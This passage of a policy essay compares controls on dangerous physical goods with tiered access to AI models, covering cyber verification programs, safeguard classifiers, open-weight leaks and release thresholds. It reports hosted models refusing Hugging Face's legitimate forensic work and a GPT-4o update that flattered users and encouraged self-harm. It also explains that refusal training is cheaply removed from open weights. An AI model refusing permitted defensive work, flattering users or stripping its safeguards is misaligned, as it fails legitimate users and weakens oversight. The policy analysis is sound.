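The benefit disappears when the share of people who switch, multiplied by the average harm of the new means, equals the average harm of the old one. If 90% switch, the substitute has to kill slightly more than 11 people on average to cancel the benefit. Suicidal people in farming regions resemble the case in the first row, and the Sri Lankan restrictions on milder pesticides may have been a real example of the last. A determined group with several good options could fall in any of the lower three rows.

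The same calculation is more encouraging for the worst weapons, because substitution hardly matters when no alternative is nearly as deadly. Suppose the restricted means would kill 10,000 people on average and the best alternative would kill ten. Even if all 60 thwarted attackers switched, they would kill 600 people instead of 600,000. Almost all the remaining deaths, 400,000, would come from the 40 attackers whom the restriction failed to stop. Substitution is therefore a serious concern when regulating fertilizer, but regulators of pathogens should worry more about attackers who get the restricted materials anyway.

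The benefits of the 1995 methamphetamine operation lasted several months. Sri Lanka's gains have lasted for decades, partly because researchers kept tracking which products were killing people and the government acted on their findings.

### Whom each control deters

Making a product safer, or banning its most dangerous versions, works best for people who act on impulse, and it doesn't require anyone to identify them in advance. Criminal record checks do little for a person in crisis, who may have no record. Delaying sales or limiting pack sizes might help. Bans also need enforcement. In Nepal, according to Our World in Data, banned pesticides are still among the leading means of suicide, and the overall suicide rate has not changed.

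Buyer checks target a different group, people whom the authorities already have reason to refuse and who won't go to much trouble to get around the checks. The gun permit studies suggest that this group is large enough to affect the homicide rate.

Lone planners fall in between. They have time but few helpers, and fear of attracting attention can lead them to choose weaker materials. Investigators believe this happened to Faisal Shahzad, whose car bomb failed to explode in Times Square, New York, in May 2010. Breivik, the Oslo bomber, testified that he had planned several bombs but made only one because the work was much harder than he expected. Suspicious-sale reports are probably most useful against people like them, although the European figures can't show how often such reports succeed.

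Organized groups and drug producers are the hardest to deter. They can divide purchases among many people, pay smugglers, and learn new methods from their failures. Cutting off a major supplier hurts them more than questioning customers at a shop counter, but the effect fades unless officials keep finding and closing the routes that replace it.

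## Tiered access to AI models run by their developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have run tiered access to hosted models since early 2026. Their tiers are most elaborate for cybersecurity, where the same request can come from a criminal or from the team defending a hospital. Attackers look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software) so they can write exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). Defenders look for the same flaws to fix them, and often write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Penetration testers go further and attack a whole system with its owner's permission. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to defenders or penetration testers.

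### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI added tiers to its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April, with stricter verification unlocking more powerful capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels. In August the company moved them to newer models and called the upper two Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

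| Tier | May 2026 | August 2026 | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General use, including checking and fixing one's own code |
| Verified | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks | Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| Most permissive | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber | Authorized attacks that test a system |

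Applicants to the upper tiers must prove their identity. OpenAI may also ask about their organization, its security skills and their planned work. Approval isn't automatic, and a large contract doesn't guarantee the top tier. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In May, even verified users on the middle tier could not get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a system, deploying malware or breaking into other people's computers.

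Filters outside OpenAI's models screen what users ask, and the models' training makes them decline some requests that pass the filters. Daybreak Blue removes only the filters. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate version of the model to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of an internal set of requests for advanced offensive cyber work with the filters on and 2.0% on Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

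So a criminal who lies their way into Daybreak Blue gets little extra help with the most dangerous tasks. The test didn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Daybreak Red refuses almost no requests, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting users and monitoring what they do to stop criminals from misusing it.

OpenAI monitors use, restricts it to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. It also strongly encourages a setting that reviews an AI agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them.

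OpenAI has loosened its rules on sharing access. In June, members could not pass access on to customers in any form. By August, OpenAI was letting companies such as IBM and Cisco build the models into security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models but does not appear to have published new tiers for them. The pattern seems to continue, though, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a "GPT-6 Cyber" in its benchmark results.

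### One model, two names

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. About 40 organizations had access, according to Axios. They joined through Project Glasswing, which aimed to let maintainers of critical software fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

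Everyone else had to wait for better safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, these had to be both strong and precise, and no developer was known to have built them. But on 9 June, less than three months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

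Anthropic managed this largely by blocking harmless queries along with dangerous ones. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate biologists. It has since narrowed the blocks.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They have the same price and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. When a safeguard flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. In most applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

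The safeguards have little effect on most users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. The safeguards restrict security work much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says those on the company's public models "block most cyber work".

The head start seems to have helped defenders. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. The figures come from Anthropic, which considers them an undercount. They don't include how many of the flaws owners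 have fixed, or how many of them attackers would have found.

### Getting verified

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older scheme for security professionals into one Cyber Verification Program. Its terms, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, are more detailed than OpenAI's:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
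| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for the Defense tier shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

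The Red Team tier requires evidence of competence and legitimacy. For example, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list the tasks they can't do on the Red Team tier. Anthropic and the US government review these applications together.

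These rules would stop some of the tricks that GAO's investigators used to obtain radioactive material. A company that existed only on paper would have no test reports. A forged certificate would risk detection, because Anthropic usually rejects screenshots and prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry. But the published terms don't mention visiting an applicant's premises, which is how American officials caught most of GAO's false companies.

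Applicants also vouch for much of their own security, including background checks on staff in the upper two tiers. Self-reporting failed badly with the fertilizer depot in West, Texas. Anthropic's software does enforce some of the rules. For instance, if an organization exceeds its user limit on the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

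No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or mass destruction of data. Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place, and biomedical researchers apply separately to a Life Sciences Verification Program, though Anthropic appears to have published much less about what they have to prove. Access continues to widen, and on 30 November verified security teams in the US public sector got Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

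Some customers can benefit from Mythos without passing these checks. Since August, companies with an enterprise subscription have been able to use it to scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. This is probably the best feature of the arrangement, since more companies can benefit without getting direct access. Similarly, a landowner who wants a tree stump removed can hire someone with an explosives licence.

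### Honest users who get blocked

Neither company appears to publish how many people apply for verification, how many it approves, or how many honest requests its safeguards block. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests.

Most of the flagged sessions are probably innocent, because serious attempts at misuse are rare, just as purchases for bomb-making are rare in European shops. But a false alarm here usually does the user little harm, because they still get an answer from a weaker model.

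van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes one such interruption. In the middle of a programming session, a message announced that the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged the work as "cyber" and that Opus 4.8 was answering instead. The classifiers, the programs that sort requests, check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so something the user never wrote can trigger them. Van de Meer went through the verification process the same day.

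That is a small burden for someone who works in security and has an identity document. A student with no employer or published work who wants to learn penetration testing could have much more trouble. The Red Team tier isn't open to individuals.

### Compared with controls on physical goods

Each part of these programs has a counterpart in the older regimes:

| Control | Physical goods | Hosted models |
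|---|---|---|
| Licence | A Swedish hobbyist's licence for strong peroxide | Verification for one tier |
| Purpose check | The customer's statement in EU law | A description of the security work |
| Transaction monitoring | Reports of suspicious sales | Automatic checks on requests, and stored conversations |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of the licence, then recovery of the goods | Switching off access |

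In a tiered system, the greatest advantage of software over physical materials is that access is easier to revoke. An authority that cancels an explosives licence still has to find the explosives, whereas an AI provider can end a customer's access in seconds, wherever the customer is. The provider can also limit the customer to one kind of task or to a weaker model. However, it cannot take back answers the customer has already saved.

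Providers can also see far more than a shopkeeper can. A gun dealer's records end at the sale, while stored conversations show what the user did with the model. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, but European sellers keep customers' statements for 18 months and DNA suppliers usually keep orders for eight years. An investigator who learns of an attack two months later might therefore find nothing. Some customers are also exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption when they use Mythos internally.

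A user's purpose is harder to judge. A fertilizer seller can check whether the delivery address is a farm, but a model receives mostly text, and a user who claims to own a server may be lying. Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent", but a competent criminal won't state it. In-house teams on the Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. That person can judge whether the test is legitimate, but the provider still has to trust the team's confirmation.

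An account is also easier to share or steal than a crate of dynamite. The lawful user may not notice the theft, and the thief can use the account from another continent. This explains why both companies have become strict about logins. From 15 December, even Anthropic's lowest cyber tier will no longer accept long-lived access keys, the codes that let software log in without a person. Such rules make theft harder but can't stop an approved employee from typing in a friend's questions. To catch that, the provider would have to notice that the account was being used for different work.

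### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, three weeks after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 to the public. It said it had also restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval.

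The episode showed that a provider can cut off access completely, whereas no government could have removed all the ammonium nitrate from farms that month. Tiering failed, however, because the order separated users by citizenship and the provider's checks were not built to do that. A subscriber needs an account and a way to pay, neither of which proves citizenship. Even a vetted American company may employ foreign engineers, and US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export even if they never leave the country.

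The current verification rules wouldn't fully solve this, because Anthropic accepts a driver's licence as proof of identity, which normally doesn't show the holder's nationality. A provider could require passports from everyone, but that would heavily burden ordinary users to enforce a rule about a few of them.

The episode also shows that wide access to a hosted model can be fragile. One order to one company can cut off millions of people at once, even if nobody has misused the model. American gun owners, by contrast, keep their guns while Congress or a court changes the law.

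### The defenders whom hosted models refused

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing downloadable AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems. Its staff asked hosted models for help with the forensic work, but the models refused, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted program.

An investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands and malicious code and ask how they work, which a filter can mistake for planning an attack. Verification is meant to distinguish investigators from attackers, but a team in the middle of an emergency can't wait for it. Anthropic's current two-day target for the Defense tier is quick by the standards of licensing offices but far too slow when an intruder may still be inside the network.

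The obvious remedy is for companies to get verified before they need help, as hospitals get licences for radioactive sources before patients arrive. Large firms can do that, but small ones often don't have a security team until something goes wrong. Providers could offer these firms temporary emergency access with close monitoring. Impostors could fake an emergency to get in, but a provider could limit the access to a few days and to defensive tasks.

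Hugging Face's response is also a clear example of the kind of substitution Gomes predicted. After a hosted model refused the work, Hugging Face moved it to a model whose maker could not monitor it. An attacker who is refused can do the same.

### How far hosted models meet the three conditions

Dangerous uses are easier to separate from useful ones with hosted AI than with dynamite, though this varies by field. Most people lose almost nothing by using Fable instead of Mythos. In cybersecurity and parts of biology, dangerous and useful requests are often identical, so providers separate the users instead, as Britain did with dynamite in 1883.

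The control point is stronger than in any of the physical regimes. A gun buyer passes one check and then owns the gun, while the provider of a hosted model can check every request. But each company controls only its own models. Someone whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, and the two decide separately whom to trust. (This power over who gets the best defensive tools has made them what Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls them in its title.)

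Leak containment works well against a single rogue user if someone notices quickly. The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many people can misuse one organization's access. But a stolen account is worth more to a thief than a stolen rifle. OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain more control of a machine. A thief with the same access could save whatever the model found before the provider closed the account, then use or sell it. Closing the account would stop the thief from making more requests, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the model's weights.

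## Why copyable model weights break the comparison

The argument from hazardous goods to AI depends on its third premise, that AI resembles those goods in the respects that make tiered regimes work. A hosted model passes this test fairly well, since its provider can check every request and cut off any user. Weights that people have downloaded or stolen lack most of the properties that make dynamite and caesium controllable:

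| Property | Regulated goods | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A stick of dynamite explodes once | Running a model leaves its weights unchanged |
| Bulk | The Oklahoma City bomb needed a truck | The largest open-weight models fit on a portable drive |
| Detection | Ports and scrapyards can pick up radiation | An encrypted copy looks like any other data |
| Supply | Few factories make dynamite | Few companies can train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can supply it |
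| Recovery | Police can seize what thieves have left | Deleting one copy leaves all the others |

Even the largest models are small enough to send over the internet. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, in October 2026. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. At half a byte to one byte each, 3 trillion of them take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, which a good office connection could send abroad in under seven hours. A developer guarding secret weights might notice that much data leaving its network, but once the weights are public, nobody is watching when strangers pass copies to each other.

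Differences between national rules also matter more for model weights than for chemicals. France can ban private purchases of strong peroxide while Sweden licenses them, and the ban still makes peroxide harder to get in Paris. If France banned a model that a Swedish website offered, a Parisian could still download it in an evening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest" between countries, partly because no single developer can control a model that has spread across borders.

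*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show why flaws are harder to correct once a model's weights are public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Later that year, it released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone install it. Hosting sites could still take the file down, which would stop many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

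AI most resembles explosives in how it is made. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator can find the few companies that do it, much as Victorian inspectors could find a dynamite factory. But unlike dynamite, which a factory has to make stick by stick, a model only has to be trained once, and other people can then copy its weights.

Pathogens are the physical material most like model weights, because a thief can grow a trace into a large stock. Growing them still requires a laboratory, some skill and time, and it can kill the thief, while copying a file has none of these requirements or dangers.

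Weights lose some of their danger with age. A model that is good at breaking into today's software will find fewer vulnerabilities once owners have patched or replaced that software. But the chemistry information in its weights will be as useful in ten years as it is now.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose a developer gives its weights to 200 vetted organizations, slightly fewer than are registered to hold select agents in the United States. Each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting a copy escape. The chance that at least one copy escapes is one minus the chance that all 200 hold on to theirs:

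1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So there is a 63% chance of a leak in the first year, even though each holder is 99.5% reliable. If an attacker needs only one copy to cause harm, there is also a 63% chance that they could get it.

Now suppose the 200 organizations hold a physical material instead, and an attacker needs ten separate diversions to collect a dangerous amount. With the same failure rate, one diversion a year is typical, and the chance of ten or more in a year is about one in ten million.

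These figures assume that the holders fail independently, so that a leak at one says nothing about the others. The results change a good deal when that assumption changes, or when the period is longer:

| Situation | Ten diversions of a material | One copy of a file |
|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, one year | About 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| Independent holders, five years | About 3% | 99% |
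| All holders fail together or not at all, one year | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the third row, all 200 holders might use the same security software, with a single flaw that opens every store at once. Shared weaknesses like this bunch failures together, so most years have none, and the file is safer than the simple calculation suggests. The material is far more dangerous, because a single failure can release it from many stores at once. Real conditions fall somewhere between fully independent failures and fully shared ones, and a smuggling ring that bribes staff at several sites would push them towards the third row.

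The five-year figure for the material is also less reassuring than the one-year figure, though it assumes that the police recover nothing and the attacker can store everything. Ten is a high number, since Ravachol needed only one quarry robbery for his bombs in Paris. The calculation therefore applies to harm too large for any single theft of the material to cause.

Each of the 200 holders would have to cut its own risk a hundredfold, to about one in 20,000, to bring the yearly risk for the file down to 1%. A developer that keeps the only copy faces only its own 0.5% risk. This is a strong argument for hosting, which lets thousands of customers use a model without giving any of them the file.

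Vetted access to weights has failed before, though nobody knows the true failure rate. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Closed weights have a better record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

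*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak of model weights the same way as a deliberate release, because in either case the developer cannot shut down what other people build with the weights.

Anyone can get a copy of an openly released model without being vetted, so the only uncertainty is when a developer will publish one with a given ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. That is an average across many tests, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. If the gap for that skill is close to the average, tiered access to a hosted model keeps the skill scarce for only a few months, unless the developers of open-weight models withhold it.

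### One file for homework and for harm

A chemistry student and a poisoner who download an open-weight model get the same file. The model's knowledge of reactions and toxicity helps them both. Developers therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves most of that knowledge in place.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and the tiers work because Anthropic runs the safeguards on its own servers. If it published Fable's weights, it would be publishing Mythos's too. An open-weight developer can supply filters with a model, but as Casper and colleagues note, a user can switch them off.

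Copying a model's weights also copies its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Research reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and by Casper and colleagues shows that this is cheap, and thousands of altered models are already in circulation.

Removing safeguards is harder with the largest models, because retraining them takes expertise and expensive computing. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, but they also point out that one altered copy can reach many people. One skilled person can do the work once, and others can download the result. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, because adapting a model for a use like customer service, even with ordinary, harmless data, sometimes makes it less likely to refuse.

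Under the European peroxide limits, a shopper who buys a 12% solution doesn't have the strong form. An open-weight model with refusal training is more like a full-strength bottle with a childproof cap. The cap prevents many accidents, but nobody would rely on it to stop a poisoner. Developers can also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model before release, which would be closer to selling the weak solution.

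### Earlier attempts to control copies

The closest precedent for government restrictions on copyable things is American export policy on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. At the start of the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could fairly easily export weak versions, usually limited to 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. Americans could use 128-bit keys, of which there are more than a trillion trillion trillion. This was in effect a concentration limit for software. Netscape, for example, made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else.

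In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. The export rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its code, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them. The weak form of encryption gave little protection. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days, using computers he already had access to.

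In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls, under pressure from software companies that were losing foreign sales and from plaintiffs who argued in court that computer code is speech. Exporters still had to notify the government in some cases, and exports to a few countries remained banned.

The policy had restricted the wrong people. Millions of ordinary users abroad had weak encryption for years because it came with their browsers, while anyone with a strong reason to hide something could get PGP. The policy also left a lasting security flaw, because researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted the old export-strength keys and that an attacker could make a modern browser use them.

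American officials seem to have learned part of this lesson. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful AI models, but it exempted weights that were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb online within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The Senate voted in 1995 to make it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions while intending or knowing that someone would use them for a crime. House and Senate negotiators replaced that provision with a study, and later removed the provision from two defence bills.

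The Justice Department's study, delivered in 1997, found that detailed instructions were already easy to get and that circumstantial evidence linked them to a number of crimes. It also warned that the constitutional protection of free speech would severely limit any general ban. In 1999 Congress finally passed a narrowed version, attached to a bill for the relief of a single company. An offender can get up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the person either intended the information to serve a federal crime of violence or gave it to someone they knew was planning one.

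The manuals themselves therefore stayed legal, and people rarely admit the intent that the law requires. One publisher came close when it conceded, for the purposes of a civil case over a handbook for contract killers, that it had meant to help criminals. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the book had no free-speech protection. A law like the 1999 one could punish a person who gave an altered AI model to a friend planning an attack, but it would not apply to a company that published weights for everybody with no particular criminal in mind.

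Files for printing guns came under the same arms-export rules as encryption. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the design of a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. In 2018 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit by letting the group publish its designs, and a federal judge declared the settlement illegal a year later, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). The files stayed in circulation throughout these legal changes.

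The government has had more success regulating gun kits, which are physical. In 2022 ATF extended the ordinary rules for gun dealers to companies that sell kits a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. These companies need a federal licence and must run background checks, keep sales records and put serial numbers on the weapons, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in March 2025 but left room for challenges over particular kits, according to Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on "ghost guns"*.

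That ruling settled only whether an existing statute gave ATF the power to make the rule. On 17 August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule violated the right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His order protects Defense Distributed and members of one gun-rights group, including people who join later, so the rule still appears to bind other sellers.

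The kit rule doesn't cover the files either, and TechSpot notes that people may still print a gun for their own use as long as it is detectable. But most people who want an untraceable gun would rather buy good parts than print bad ones, and regulators can find a parts seller because it has an address and a bank account. Kit sellers are a control point, much as DNA suppliers became one after scientists published the genomes of dangerous viruses.

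### Manuals were always copyable

Defenders of open weights can reply that dangerous text has circulated for over a century without causing constant massacres. Johann Most's bomb manual came out in 1885, and anarchists outside Russia killed fewer than five people a year. The Justice Department found in 1997 that anyone could get bomb-making instructions, yet large bombings stayed rare. Few people want to commit mass murder, and most of those who do lack the skill, patience or helpers to follow instructions they already have.

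This is probably the best of the replies, and it shows that information alone is seldom enough to carry out an attack. It is less convincing if AI supplies some of the missing skill. Unlike a manual, a model can keep answering a user's questions, including questions about which step they got wrong.

Two experiments published in February 2026 tested how much this helps beginners in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices worked on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts using the internet had attempted four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those.

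The other experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. About half had AI models with their safety filters switched off. The AI made no significant difference to the share who completed the whole series, which was 5.2% with it and 6.6% without. Hands-on skill was still the obstacle, as sceptics of DNA screening have long argued.

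The laboratory result supports the comparison with manuals, at least for the models of mid-2025. Anyone can now download models as strong as those, so the result is mildly reassuring about some of the weights already in circulation. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and it doesn't apply to cybersecurity, which has no laboratory step. A model working as an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, which no manual could do.

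### Large models need costly hardware

Someone who has a model's 3-terabyte file still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least a full server of specialised chips just to hold its weights in memory. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot ran short of computing power when it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later. Hardware therefore limits how many people can use the largest models at once and how many copies an attacker can run.

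The need for chips is a much weaker limit on a person who needs a few days of help. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour per chip, renting sixteen suitable chips for ten hours would cost $480. The attacker may not have to rent chips at all, because once weights are published, any company can offer the model as a service with whatever safeguards it chooses.

Running a model with a given ability also takes less and less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models for the tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The cost of hardware is therefore a barrier to running the most capable models, but for any particular ability that barrier may last only about a year.

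### How much risk does a release add?

A more general reply is that regulators should count only the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for measuring this "marginal risk". It found that the risk was low in some cases, and that there was too little research at the time to tell how large it was in others, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The US Commerce Department's NTIA reached a similar view the same year. According to Toh and Jain, the agency thought the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed.

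If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding a new one achieves very little and deprives honest users of it. OpenAI applied this reasoning before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, compared them with existing open-weight models, and judged the added risk small.

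The same paper warns that if every developer reasons this way, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose each new model raises the risk of a mass attack by 10% over what was available before, which might look acceptable on its own. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though every release passed the test. Regulators of physical materials have less of this problem because most of last year's fertilizer has already been used. Model weights remain available and accumulate, so regulators also need a fixed baseline, such as what a determined person could do with books and a search engine.

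Marginal risk is also a poor guide for the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold. Its developer can't point to an equivalent model already available, and releasing it would create the baseline that later developers could cite.

Open release can also reduce risk, and any calculation of its risk has to subtract that reduction. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 meeting on openness and AI safety, cites the long debate over whether to publish software tools that both attackers and defenders can use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described a consensus among security experts that publication helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. Hugging Face's use of a downloaded model to investigate its own break-in fits that view.

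The argument that open weights also help defenders is strongest for software, because a fix is as easy to copy as an attack and can reach millions of computers in a day, although many owners are slow to install it. The argument is much weaker for biology. If someone used an open-weight model to help start an outbreak, other people could use the same model to help design a vaccine, but they would still need months to test, manufacture and distribute it.

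## Controls that remain when weights are public

A developer can't recall published weights, but before release it chooses what goes into them and whether to publish them. Anyone who wants to cause mass harm with a downloaded model still needs computing power, and often materials, equipment and skill. Governments and companies can act at each of these points, though some offer far more control than others.

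### Testing before release

A release threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which a developer does not release a model's weights. Refusal training is easy to remove, so the developer has to test a version of the model modified as a hostile user might modify it, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Most thresholds are written in words, not numbers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, the company said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

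*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes building such thresholds into a tiered system for open weights. Government AI safety institutes would first work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to describe specific threats and write tests for them, then agree on risk thresholds, ideally shared between countries. Before publishing a model, a developer would have to show that it was safe enough, for instance with a "safety case", a set of precise claims backed by evidence.

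Most models would probably fall below the thresholds, and anyone could download them. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was clearly useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, under security rules like those for medical databases. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that prevents them from copying its weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would withhold the model.

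The sandbox is the most convincing part of tiered access because the weights never leave the developer's control. Vetted downloads are the weakest part. A leak from a medical database is bad, but it exposes only the patients in it, whereas anyone can use leaked weights. Each approved holder also increases the chance of a leak.

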